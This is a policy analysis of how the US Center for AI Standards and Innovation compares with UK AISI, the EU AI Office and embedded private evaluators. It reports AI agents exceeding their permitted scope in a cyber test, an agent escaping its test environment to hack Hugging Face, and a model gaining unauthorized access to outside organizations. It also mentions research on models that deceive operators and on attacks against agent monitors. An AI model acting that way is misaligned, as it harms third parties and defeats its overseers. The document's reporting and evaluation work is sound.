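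The laboratories also depend on the developers they would test. Oak Ridge researchers got early access to Google's AlphaEvolve, a system that improves computer code, and used it to make scientific software run better on the Frontier supercomputer. One of them said that work that might have taken months took days, according to MeriTalk's *Oak Ridge National Laboratory Explores How AI Can Accelerate Scientific Discovery*. Livermore had made Claude available across its laboratory of nearly 10,000 employees, according to Axios' *These federal agencies may have a Claude problem now* (2026). The department has also offered land at four of its sites for private AI data centers, the American Nuclear Society's *Data centers planned at four DOE sites* (2025) reported.

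A scientist who finds a serious danger in a model may therefore be criticizing a product that colleagues use every day, made by a company that rents land from the department or gives it early access to new tools. The scientist may report the danger anyway, but outsiders would have reason to question a favorable result, especially if the details were secret. Lawmakers who count the department's supercomputing agreement as an advantage should also count it as a conflict of interest.

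Giving the Energy Department power over AI developers would recreate a conflict that Congress tried to end in 1974. The Atomic Energy Commission, one of the department's predecessors, both promoted nuclear power and regulated its safety, and critics thought it usually favored promotion. Congress abolished the commission that year. It gave safety regulation to the new Nuclear Regulatory Commission, and research and promotion to an agency that became part of the Energy Department in 1977.

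NIST has a smaller version of this conflict, since it contributes two projects to the Genesis Mission and its center is supposed to help American industry. The laboratories could reduce their conflict by having each developer's models tested by a laboratory that doesn't rely on that developer's products. Los Alamos and Livermore already do something similar when they review each other's work on warheads.

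Depending on a developer's products also creates a political problem. On February 27, 2026, Trump ordered agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology. An NNSA spokesperson then said the department was reviewing "all existing contracts and uses" of it (Salem, 2026, *Trump, Anthropic feud has potential implications for NNSA*). It is not publicly known whether this interrupted the nuclear work. The center kept its agreement with Anthropic through the dispute.

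### Secrecy and standards

A laboratory that handles nuclear secrets has to check what its staff publish about them. Hawley and Blumenthal's bill calls for classified testing in general, although much of what it covers isn't secret. For example, the department would study models that deceive their operators, a subject on which university researchers already publish. A weapons laboratory that did this research in secret would lose their help. Congress could reduce this problem by requiring secrecy only where the subject needs it, since the department already publishes a great deal of unclassified science.

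NIST also has more experience in getting companies to agree on methods. In October 2026 Scale AI, a company that supplies data and tests to AI developers, published a chemistry benchmark called DualChem through a partnership with the center. The benchmark is meant to help agencies judge the risk of using models in chemistry, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026). At least some work on chemical risks can therefore be done outside a weapons laboratory. The laboratories also have ties to industry, and the House Science Committee counted more than 40 Fortune 500 companies among their users. But helping a company with its own research, for example by letting it use an X-ray source, is different from developing a standard that also has to work for its competitors.

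### Which risks suit the laboratories

The case for the laboratories is strongest for nuclear weapons. A center at NIST would always have to rely on the laboratories' weapons designers to judge a model's answers, so it makes sense for Energy to keep the lead. The ATOMIC Act would add compulsory access and leave the rest of the arrangement as it is. The laboratories are also well suited to testing for attacks on power grids, because their staff understand the equipment and can simulate it.

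Tests for chemical and biological risks are harder to assign. The laboratories should run those that depend on secrets from past weapons programs. But a good uplift trial also needs volunteers, ordinary laboratory space and people who know how novices use chatbots. Universities and companies can provide these, and the center is better placed than the laboratories to bring them together.

There is little reason to give Energy the lead on general hacking ability, because the NSA and the center have more relevant experience. The case is also weak for agents that escape human control, since designing warheads doesn't teach anyone how to tell whether an agent is hiding what it can do. The Senate bill would also have the department collect data on damage to civil liberties and labor markets, which a weapons laboratory is especially poorly equipped to judge.

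Congress could leave the center at NIST and still get more from the laboratories by paying for a fixed amount of their scientists' time. If one scientist costs $400,000 a year with overhead, 25 would cost $10 million. That equals the center's entire appropriation but is about 0.03% of what the White House requested for the NNSA.

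## Has NIST protected the testers from political control?

Since January 2025, political officials have changed the center's mission, removed one of its directors and, according to press reports, stopped it from publishing some of its findings. The argument for NIST is that its scientific culture keeps measurement apart from politics, and nothing public suggests that these officials have changed a test score. If Congress moved the center to the Energy Department, the center would still answer to a cabinet secretary whom the president can dismiss.

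### The cuts of early 2025

Elizabeth Kelly left the institute in early February 2025, about two weeks after Trump took office. Reuters reported at the time that nobody from the institute would join the American delegation to an AI summit in Paris.

Later that month, press reports said NIST was preparing to dismiss about 500 probationary employees, who are usually in their first year or two and easy to fire. The institute was only a year old, so its staff had more reason to worry than those in NIST's older laboratories. In March NIST dismissed about 70 people, and it is unclear how many worked on AI testing. The administration was cutting staff across the government, so these dismissals are poor evidence that it objected to the institute's findings. But being part of NIST did not protect a new office from the general cuts.

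### The new mission

When Lutnick renamed the institute in June 2025, he complained that censorship and regulation had been used "under the guise of national security". He removed the word "safety" from its name and dropped some of its broader work. In 2023, for example, Commerce had wanted the institute to help develop ways of authenticating AI-generated content, which its present mission doesn't mention.

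The center kept its agreements with developers and its tests for cyber, biological and chemical dangers. NIST says the center will focus on "demonstrable risks". That phrase could exclude dangers that are still partly theoretical, but the center's joint practices of October 2026 are about agents that escape human control.

Lutnick also gave the center work on foreign models and a duty to guard against foreign regulation of American technology. That duty can conflict with testing, because if the center reports that an American model is dangerous, it gives foreign regulators an argument for the rules the center is supposed to oppose.

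An elected government is entitled to change an agency's priorities, and Lutnick did so openly. Deciding what scientists study is ordinary politics, as long as officials don't dictate the findings.

### Two directors in three months

In April 2026 the administration picked Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, to lead the center. The White House removed him after four days. Transformer attributed the removal partly to the administration's dislike of Anthropic, which the Pentagon had declared a supply-chain risk the month before. *Head of America's AI safety agency resigns after three months*, from The Next Web, also linked the removal to Anthropic and noted that nobody had explained it publicly in any detail.

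Letting someone test the models of a recent employer and its competitors raises a legitimate concern. But agencies normally handle such conflicts by keeping the person out of certain decisions, and the administration presumably knew where Burns had worked when it chose him. If the reports about Anthropic are right, the White House removed a scientific director because of its quarrel with a company whose models he would have tested.

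Burns's successor, Chris Fall, had led the Energy Department's Office of Science during Trump's first term, according to the Daily Signal article *SCOOP* (Mitchell, 2026). Fall resigned in July. A Commerce official told Axios that his appointment had always been temporary and that NIST's director, Arvind Raman, had already spent several weeks reviewing candidates (Axios, *Scoop*, 2026). Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House committee on competition with China, wrote in a letter to Lutnick that the White House had "ousted" both men (Khanna, 2026). In the letter, he also wrote that Fall resigned, and there is much less public evidence that the White House forced out Fall than that it forced out Burns.

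Commerce expected to name a new director within weeks. Almost 16 weeks later, the Associated Press reported that Raman was still filling in. He may give the center some protection, since he is a scientist and the Senate has confirmed him. But he also has the rest of NIST to run, and the president can dismiss him. He could fill in indefinitely, because the legal time limits on acting officials apply only to posts that need Senate confirmation, and the center's directorship doesn't.

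### The missing page and the halt in June

In May 2026 the Commerce Department took down its web page about the new testing agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI. The removal hid very little, because the press had already covered the agreements. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) had also quoted a spokesperson who said the older partnerships with Anthropic and OpenAI were "ongoing".

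The halt in publishing was more serious. On June 9 the Wall Street Journal reported, citing unnamed sources, that administration officials had told the center to pause its public reports on AI models while they carried out Trump's June order. According to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, the Journal named National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross as one of the officials responsible. The center was expected to keep testing and share its results within the government. Some officials thought the June order gave a new group work the center was already doing.

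A White House spokeswoman told the Journal only that many agencies were contributing to Trump's AI agenda. In late June the Republican senator Ted Budd asked Cairncross and Michael Kratsios, the White House science director, to let the center publish again where possible. Budd argued in his letter that published findings help other researchers (Office of Senator Budd, *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models*, 2026). As an example, he said the center's reports on security flaws in DeepSeek's models had helped American businesses avoid unsafe products.

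### The reports that still came out

The center nevertheless published two assessments of Chinese models in July. Z.ai released GLM-5.2 on June 16, a week after the Journal's report. The center finished its assessment on July 8 and released it on July 17, according to NIST's *CAISI Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026). On July 23, the center and UK AISI published a joint assessment of Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.

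Officials don't seem to have explained why they allowed these reports. They may have lifted the pause in July, but one might then expect reports on American models too, and none seems to have appeared. The pause may have covered only assessments of American models, or officials may have approved reports one by one; either would fit what the center published. The Kimi K3 report was also politically useful to Lutnick, who cited it as proof that the United States was still ahead.

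Even so, the center could publish some results for American models. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) includes scores on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known flaws in the Chrome browser into working attacks. Anthropic's Mythos Preview scored 57.2%, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 40.7% and GLM-5.2 scored 21.4%. The center had tested the American models with some safeguards switched off. The public could learn how well Mythos Preview attacks software only from this comparison in a report about a Chinese model.

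The halt also changed less for American models than it might seem, because the center's only known public reports on pre-release tests of those models were already 18 months old in June. The difference was that officials had now reportedly told the center not to publish.

The two July reports don't read as if officials had rewritten them. The center said GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open-weight model at its release, which put it ahead of American ones. It also found that none of the publicly available hijacking attacks worked on GLM-5.2 when the model acted as an agent. But it disputed Z.ai's claim that the model coded better than Anthropic's Opus 4.7. On the center's own software test, GLM-5.2 did much worse than the older Opus 4.6.

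NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) is similarly careful. Kimi K3 completed a simulated attack on a company's network in one of ten attempts, while the best American models succeeded in six or seven. The assessment describes this ability as "no longer exclusive to a small set of models", but warns that the result might overstate what the model could do against a real company because the simulated network had no defenders.

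Accurate reports can still mislead if officials choose which ones to release. Suppose the center tests the safeguards of ten models and three fail. If officials release only the seven good results, every published figure is correct, but readers may conclude that safeguards never fail. NIST's careful methods can't prevent this, because officials make the selection after the scientists have finished.

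A subject can also disappear from the reports. Trump's 2025 AI Action Plan told the center to study whether Chinese models follow the Communist Party's censorship and, "as appropriate", to publish the results. NIST's earlier evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking, which Moonshot AI released in November 2025, found the model highly censored in Chinese but relatively uncensored in English, Spanish and Arabic. The GLM-5.2 report has no section on censorship, and the Kimi K3 report covers only hacking. Khanna asked Lutnick whether the center would test for censorship in future. Leaving out censorship is odd, because such results would embarrass China and not an American company. The center may have lacked the time, especially for the Kimi K3 report, which it finished within a week of the model's release.

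The center seems to have published no new model assessments after July, but it continued to publish guidance, including joint practices on escaped agents in October and a draft on measuring uplift on November 24. The Associated Press wrote in November that the center had stopped publishing its research, which was true of the assessments but not of the guidance.

Khanna had given Lutnick until September 1 to explain the removals, the missing web page and the halt, but no reply seems to be public. Earlier in August, five Democratic senators had asked how the administration decided to limit access to advanced models (Washington Examiner's *Senate Democrats ask Trump administration for answers on advanced AI models* (2026)). Their letter, which Senator Schiff's office published, went to three cabinet secretaries, the White House chief of staff, Kratsios and Cairncross. The senators didn't write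 to anyone at NIST, which suggests they thought the decisions were being made elsewhere.

### The Super Intelligence Force

On October 4, 2026, Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force to coordinate the government's work on AI. CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"* names four leaders, who report to Trump and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles: Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence; Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the FTC; Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer; and Scott Kupor, who runs the federal personnel office. Carter (2026), in *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*, adds Vice President JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. None of the six works for the Commerce Department.

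The group has 120 days to report on AI's risks and opportunities and recommend what the government should do, according to STL.News' *Trump Creates 'Super Intelligence Force' for AI Policy* (2026), which cites Reuters. If the period began with the announcement, the report is due around February 1, 2027. The group will also examine how the government learns about AI incidents, although the center and the NSA have asked companies to report some of them.

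About a week after the announcement, CNA reported a plan to move three of the center's senior officials to the White House. On November 8 the Associated Press reported that officials at the center had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Its headline, that staff "are reporting" there, is stronger than the article's claim. The account comes from two unnamed former government officials and doesn't identify the office. The White House didn't answer specific questions about the center, and neither it nor Commerce seems to have confirmed or denied the arrangement by early December.

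### What closeness to the White House might do

Some people told the Associated Press that working closer to Trump could give the center more prominence and perhaps more money. The center appears to have had little influence on the decision to restrict Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models in June. A technical adviser involved in that decision might have told officials how serious the bypass was before they acted.

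The White House also seems to need the center's help. Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* (2026) reported in June that Cairncross's head of policy planned to leave, which would further reduce the administration's technical expertise. In July, Transformer mentioned reports that the center would play a "crucial" part in the voluntary standards the White House was preparing.

UK AISI's chief technology officer, Jade Leung, also advises the British prime minister. The institute still works with developers, and companies have publicly credited it with finding flaws in their models. So testers can be close to political leaders and remain useful. But Leung's role is public, whereas under an informal arrangement outsiders can't tell who gave the center an instruction or whether the center had to follow it.

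Critics worry that officials could alter or suppress findings to please the technology industry. Officials could also do so to hurt a company they dislike. Suppose the White House wants to restrict such a company's model, and the evaluators find its safeguards strong. The evaluators report to people who want a different answer, and they remember what happened to Burns. They may not falsify a score, but they might test the safeguards for another week without doing the same for a competitor's model.

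The arrangement may also make developers more cautious about what they tell the center. One of the main reasons for putting the testers in NIST was that companies could speak freely to an agency that can't punish them. But the leaders of the Super Intelligence Force include the head of the FTC, which can punish them. If what a developer tells the center reaches the White House informally, the developer can't easily know who else will hear it.

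Amos Toh of the Brennan Center, a legal research group, told the Associated Press that appointing Clayton and Michael treats model safety as a national security matter to be decided in secret. He said it also pushes aside consumer protection, privacy and civil rights. He thought officials should explain such decisions in public.

So far there is more evidence for the critics' worries than for the promised benefits. Officials have removed a director and reportedly stopped publication of reports, while the White House arrangement seems to have brought no new money or formal influence. But the halt in publication came months before that arrangement, so the arrangement can't have caused it. Officials could already control what the center published when its staff worked entirely within Commerce.

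### What survived

The center has kept at least some of its technical expertise. In July 2026 Paul Christiano was still its head of AI safety, more than two years after NIST employees reportedly threatened to resign over his appointment. He had stayed through changes of president and mission and under two directors. Two unnamed sources told Transformer that the center was testing models and doing research as before, and the July reports support their account. The Associated Press wrote in November that the center had lost staff, but didn't say how many. Moving three senior officials to the White House would be a bigger loss for such a small office, unless they kept working on the tests.

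NIST may deserve some credit for this continuity. It had career managers and established procedures that didn't depend on who ran the center, and evaluators could keep working during a vacancy. But the administration also wanted the testing to continue. NIST will find it harder to protect the testers if the White House decides it doesn't want the results. In 1953 the agency's director got his job back after the battery additive dispute, partly because scientists protested loudly about results they could check. Outside scientists can't check tests of unreleased models, and they may not know which results officials have withheld.

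### Would legal protection have helped?

A statute could have prevented some of these events, depending on its terms. If Congress had passed a law in 2024, it could have stopped Lutnick from dropping any duties written into it. But a law that only created the office would not have protected Burns or kept the center publishing reports. The bill that the House Science Committee approved in June 2026 would still let the Commerce Secretary choose the director and let the center decide whether to publish.

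A fixed term for the director would not by itself stop a president from dismissing them early, under a Supreme Court decision from 1897. In August 2025 Trump fired the commissioner of the Bureau of Labor Statistics, Erika McEntarfer, hours after a weak jobs report, although the law gives the commissioner a four-year term. To prevent that, Congress would also have to allow dismissal only for reasons such as neglect or misconduct. The Supreme Court has struck down several such limits since 2010, but mostly for officials with much more power than a testing director would have, so a limit for this post might survive.

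With a protected term, Burns could have argued that having worked for Anthropic was neither neglect nor misconduct. But the White House could have avoided that argument by never appointing him or by leaving the post to an acting director. A protected term would also make it harder to remove a director who was incompetent or too close to the industry.

A duty to publish would probably have protected the testers better. After firing McEntarfer, Trump had no easy way to stop the next jobs report, because the bureau announces its release dates in advance and everyone would have noticed a missing report. It came out on schedule in September and was also weak. The AI center has no such schedule, so outsiders can't tell whether a missing report is late, is being kept secret or was never written.

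Congress could require the center to publish basic facts within, say, 60 days of a model's release, including which version it tested, for how long and for which dangers. The center could be allowed to withhold test questions, unfixed flaws and classified results, but it would have to explain each decision to Congress in writing. Under such a law, officials could not have quietly stopped all the center's reports in June 2026. They could still have classified many of the findings, and a developer that did not want a report could still have refused the test.

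## Would a ministry, a regulator or private auditors do better?

Critics blame the center's weaknesses on its home in NIST, its lack of legal power or its small budget. All three have been present from the start, so it's impossible to tell from the center's record alone which matters most. Comparing it with other testers helps to separate their effects. The UK's AISI can't compel developers either, but it has far more money. The European Union's AI Office can demand information and fine companies. Private evaluators have no legal power, but some of them now work inside the developers' offices.

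### A richer institute in a British ministry

UK AISI closely resembles the center in two respects. It is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, a ministry that also promotes Britain's technology companies, and no act of Parliament establishes it.

The main difference between the British institute and the center is money. The institute received £240 million in 2025 and spends about £66 million (a little under $90 million) a year, according to Mint's *AI oversight*, an opinion column. In October 2026 the government promised it another £120 million, AFP's *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* reported. That pledge is roughly 16 times the center's annual appropriation, though it may have to last several years. The same budget included £40 million for a new unit to investigate AI agents that go out of control, according to Professional Security's *Budget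 comments*.

Transformer's funding and staffing figures imply that the institute also has nearly twice as much money per employee as the center, and it can spend the difference on salaries and computing.

For example, OpenAI said that on July 25, 2026, the institute began a cyber evaluation in which agents had to break into three connected simulated networks and retrieve a hidden flag. The instructions listed which networks they could attack and several systems they could not. The testers switched off the OpenAI model's cyber safeguards and gave the agents live internet access so that they could download tools as a human attacker would. On August 3 the institute told OpenAI that some agents had gone beyond the permitted scope. It had found 19 such events, two involving GPT-5.6 Sol and 17 involving another developer's models.

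The finding shows that realistic tests carry risks, because an agent with internet access can reach systems outside the exercise. The numbers don't show which developer's models are more likely to break the rules, because they also depend on how often the testers ran each model.

The institute has close ties to the security services. It works with the National Cyber Security Centre, which is part of GCHQ, Britain's counterpart to the NSA. Transformer reported that a former chief AI officer at GCHQ became the institute's interim director in September 2025. The American center has similar partners in the TRAINS Taskforce, so these links alone don't explain why the British institute is better known. Transformer also reported that the institute's work feeds into British regulation, which gives other officials a reason to read its findings.

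Being part of a ministry is the least convincing explanation for the British institute's greater visibility. The American center also sits in a ministry that promotes industry, the Commerce Department, and in both countries a minister can redirect the testers without a new law. Money better explains why developers credit the British testers with finding flaws. It doesn't explain why the center publishes so little. The center published detailed reports on American models in 2024, when its appropriation was no larger than it is now, and officials reportedly told it to stop in 2026.

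Political backing therefore seems to matter at least as much as money. Rishi Sunak's Conservative government created the institute, and its Labour successor kept it and raised its funding. But neither money nor political backing guarantees access, since Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos 5.1 from the institute in September 2026.

### A regulator in Brussels

The European Union's AI Act puts duties directly on developers of general-purpose models. If a developer uses more than 10^25 operations to train a model, the law presumes that the model poses a "systemic risk". That threshold is a tenth of the one in Biden's 2023 order. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B would have exceeded it, but fell well short of Biden's. The developer of a model above the threshold must notify the European Commission within two weeks, test the model, reduce its serious risks and report serious incidents. The risks include weapons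 of mass destruction, hacking, harmful manipulation and loss of control, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026).

On August 2, 2026, the Commission's AI Office gained the power to enforce these duties. The Commission can demand documents from developers. If those aren't enough, it can request access to the model, including its source code, and evaluate it or appoint outside experts to do so. In extreme cases, it can make a developer restrict, withdraw or recall a model, according to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026). It can also fine developers of general-purpose models up to 3% of their worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

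The office sent its first formal requests within a month. In one set, it asked developers about security, outside evaluations and how they monitor their models after release, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. It sent the other set to more than 30 companies that had not published detailed summaries of their training data.

Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* notes that the AI Office called these requests "simple". A company may ignore a simple request about an AI system, as opposed to the model inside it, but can be fined for a false answer. Mondaq's article describes requests about models as binding. No company is publicly known to have refused to answer.

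The EU AI Office asked both OpenAI and Anthropic for more information, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which cites Euronews. That summer, an OpenAI agent had escaped its test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and an Anthropic model had gained unauthorized access to three outside organizations. The office had found the companies' voluntary disclosures insufficient. The American center could also have asked for more information, but the companies could have refused.

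Legal experts disagree about whether the Act covers these incidents, probably in part because it applies to models on the European market and the agents were running in tests. The office's powers are generally clearer after a model's release than before it. Companies that follow the EU's voluntary code of practice send the office a safety report by the time they put a model on the market, but the center can sometimes test a model before then.

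The office has not yet shown how well it can test AI models. In 2025 it had more than 125 staff, including many lawyers and policy specialists, and the Commission offered about €9 million in contracts for outside help assessing dangers such as biological weapons and loss of control. Mätzler reports that the office has since appointed a lead scientific adviser to support its testing. According to etailment, in September 2026 the Commission was still building its own secure test environments and was in close contact with Anthropic and OpenAI.

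By early December the office did not seem to have published a model evaluation or fined a developer under these rules. Four months is a short time for either. The Commission has fined American companies under other laws, including Google, which it fined €890 million in July for breaching its rules on digital markets.

### Auditors whom developers choose

On September 29, 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a one-page set of voluntary promises. Microsoft, which has an agreement with the center, did not sign. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) describes the accord's four layers of control. Each company monitors its models and tries to stop them from hacking other systems, an internal team checks that the controls work, and an outside auditor or evaluator checks them again. An independent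 committee of the company's board receives the reports and makes sure problems are fixed.

Under the accord, the government does not choose the auditors or prescribe a test method, as Business Standard's *US AI accord* pointed out. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, objected that the accord doesn't define who is qualified, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Desai runs a company that sells AI audits, so stricter rules might help her business, but she is right that these rules are missing. A developer could hire the firm that designed its controls to audit them, and limit the audit to the parts most likely to pass.

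Embedded evaluators, who work inside a company, could learn more than testers who receive only a finished model. On September 12, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to admit them, and Sam Altman soon made the same promise for OpenAI. By October 15, six employees of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, had office space at Anthropic and access similar to that of the company's own risk assessors. They could not see customer data, legally privileged information or the architecture of the models, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings, but it can require narrow redactions. METR may publicly object to these redactions without revealing the redacted text.

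Anthropic has given other evaluators less freedom. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, needs Anthropic's approval to publish. Two people told Reuters that as late as October 5, Anthropic and OpenAI were both seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish (*Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews*). Anthropic said this did not accurately describe all of its talks, and OpenAI denied seeking approval over the full text of reports.

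OpenAI signed agreements with METR and three other evaluators on November 16. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the blogger thezvi welcomed the agreements but thought they fell well short of Altman's promise. Apollo Research will have six people at OpenAI for four months to study whether models could secretly work against the company. Transluce will spend six weeks on the quality of OpenAI's own tests, and cannot publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. None of the four will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments.

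### Who picks, pays and dismisses the auditor

At both companies, the developer picks the evaluators and can end or narrow their access. Payment varies. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic will pay Accenture, whose AI business Faculty will be an embedded evaluator, and that the two companies already run a joint business group. Yet Anthropic requires that evaluators not depend on it financially, according to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*. Accenture earns far more elsewhere, so it doesn't depend on Anthropic to survive, but it has a business relationship to protect.

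METR is in a stronger position. In August 2026 it announced that it had raised commitments of about $71 million in six months, seven times the center's annual appropriation. It has also criticized a developer's work. In May, METR (2026) concluded that part of an Anthropic risk report did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because of the size and framing of a staff survey.

However, even a well-funded evaluator needs the developer's permission to get access. METR and Redwood Research, another nonprofit, visited OpenAI to investigate the Hugging Face attack. They planned a two-day visit but needed six days over three visits, and got a more complete set of transcripts only on the last one, according to Reuters. OpenAI redacted confidential information from their report. The investigators stood by their findings, but said they had written and edited the report with the concern that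 it could discourage developers from inviting outsiders after future incidents. Critics worry that the need to keep developers' cooperation could affect the center's reports too.

Employees may also be cautious about dealing with outside evaluators. OpenAI dismissed three people in October for what it called breaches of its rules on sensitive information. Two of them believed they were dismissed over how they had communicated with outside evaluators, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight*. OpenAI disputed their account.

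Anthropic compares embedded evaluators to the government examiners who work inside large banks, though it concedes the comparison is imperfect. The biggest difference is that a bank can't choose its examiners or send them away, even though it may pay fees to its regulator. The Decoder reported that Anthropic, in its proposals for federal rules, suggests a system for rating and assigning evaluators to stop companies from seeking out a lenient one.

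Such a system has worked in another field. In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories normally chose and paid the auditors who measured their pollution. In an experiment published in 2013, Esther Duflo and three other economists instead randomly assigned auditors to some factories. A central fund paid these auditors a fixed fee, and they knew that others might recheck their readings. They were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the pollution limit, and their factories polluted less. The experiment changed several things at once, so it can't show whether choice, payment or rechecking mattered most. Pollution is also easier to measure than an AI model's ability to deceive.

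States can require audits, and Illinois has adopted an audit law for frontier developers. California's 2025 law only requires large developers to disclose the extent to which they used outside evaluators. If audits are compulsory, a developer can't skip them, but it can still choose a lenient auditor unless the law gives that choice to someone else. The draft federal system for licensing auditors could keep out incompetent firms, but Congress would also have to decide who chooses and pays the auditors.

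### The four arrangements compared

| | US center | UK AISI | EU AI Office | Private evaluators |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Access | By agreement, often before release | By agreement, often before release | By legal demand, mainly after release | By contract, sometimes during training |
| Power to compel | None | None | Can demand documents, evaluate models, order recalls and impose fines | None of their own |
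| Budget | $10 million a year, plus a temporary loan | About £66 million a year, with £120 million more promised | No known figure for model testing | Varies; METR raised about $71 million in commitments |
| Publication | No known model assessments since July 2026 | Some reports of its own; developers also credit its findings | No known model evaluations yet | Often allowed, with redactions by the developer |
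| Independence from developers | Needs their consent | Needs their consent | Strong in law | Developers choose evaluators and sometimes pay them |
| Independence from politicians | Weak | Weak in law, but ministers support it | Part of the Commission, which also negotiates trade | Strong |

The table gives little evidence that the center finds few flaws because it lacks legal power, since UK AISI and METR lack it too. In October 2026, METR reported that one of its employees and one from Redwood had spent three weeks attacking OpenAI's system for monitoring its own agents and had found several new weaknesses. This suggests that deep access can sometimes make up for a small staff. The center could easily afford two people for such work, though an uplift trial or a large cyber test would need much more money.

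Legal power matters more when a company refuses to cooperate. Of the four, only the AI Office can compel a company to answer, and only where the Act applies. The companies' replies are not public, so the Office has yet to show that compelled answers are more informative to a regulator than voluntary ones. Its experience so far suggests that Congress could give an agency power over developers well before the agency had the staff and computers to test their models.

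Defenders of NIST argue that companies share more with testers who can't punish them. METR, which has desks at Anthropic, fits this argument, since no government tester is publicly known to have such wide access. But Anthropic also refused to give a model to UK AISI, which can't punish it either, and the two companies have kept talking to the Commission, which does have that power. A lack of power may make cooperation easier, but companies also care about who the testers are, how much work the testing creates and what the testers will publish.

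NIST's reputation does not seem essential to effective testing. UK AISI had no long scientific record when it began in 2023, yet within two years OpenAI and Anthropic were changing their safeguards in response to its findings. The British case also gives critics little reason to expect much from moving the US center to another department. The British testers are just as exposed to politicians as the American ones, and have done well because politicians supported them.

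Private evaluators could not replace the center's work on weapons. OpenAI itself argues that the federal government has classified intelligence, weapons expertise and secure computers that no company can replicate. In the Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026), Logan Koepke of the technology nonprofit Upturn asks what role government testing has if companies hire their own evaluators. One role is for government specialists to judge whether a model's answer about a pathogen is dangerous, while private evaluators study how a company trains and monitors its models.

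NIST could also help close the gap that Desai described. The accord leaves the companies to work out standards among themselves, but Brookings argued in 2025 that only a government agency could bring everyone concerned together to agree on how to measure risks. NIST already accredits private laboratories that test products such as voting machines and encryption software. It could accredit AI auditors too without becoming a regulator, and customers or lawmakers could then require audits by accredited firms.

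### Most of the developers are American

The comparison's main weakness is that it treats the four arrangements as interchangeable, even though most frontier developers are American. An American company that refuses UK AISI loses some goodwill with the British government, but refusing its own government risks export controls, lost federal contracts and political pressure. The center's agreements may therefore be harder to refuse than Britain's, even though they are formally voluntary.

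The EU influences American developers mainly through access to its market. A developer that dislikes the AI Office's demands can delay a European release while selling elsewhere, and may never offer its most dangerous models in Europe. An American regulator could reach a developer's offices, staff and computers before any release. If Congress gave the center the AI Office's powers, those powers would probably have more effect than they do in the EU, and would also do more damage if officials misused them.

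Politicians are also less willing to hear about flaws in models from their own country's companies. Google DeepMind is based in London, but it belongs to an American company, and Britain has no independent developer of similar importance. British ministers therefore lose little when their institute finds a flaw in a leading model. American officials have told the center to support an industry they see as part of a race with China, and a bad result for an American model may embarrass them.

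UK AISI also depends on American policy. The most important models it tests belong to American companies, which mostly train them in the United States. If the US government stopped those companies from sharing unreleased models with foreign governments, UK AISI would lose access to them despite its larger budget.
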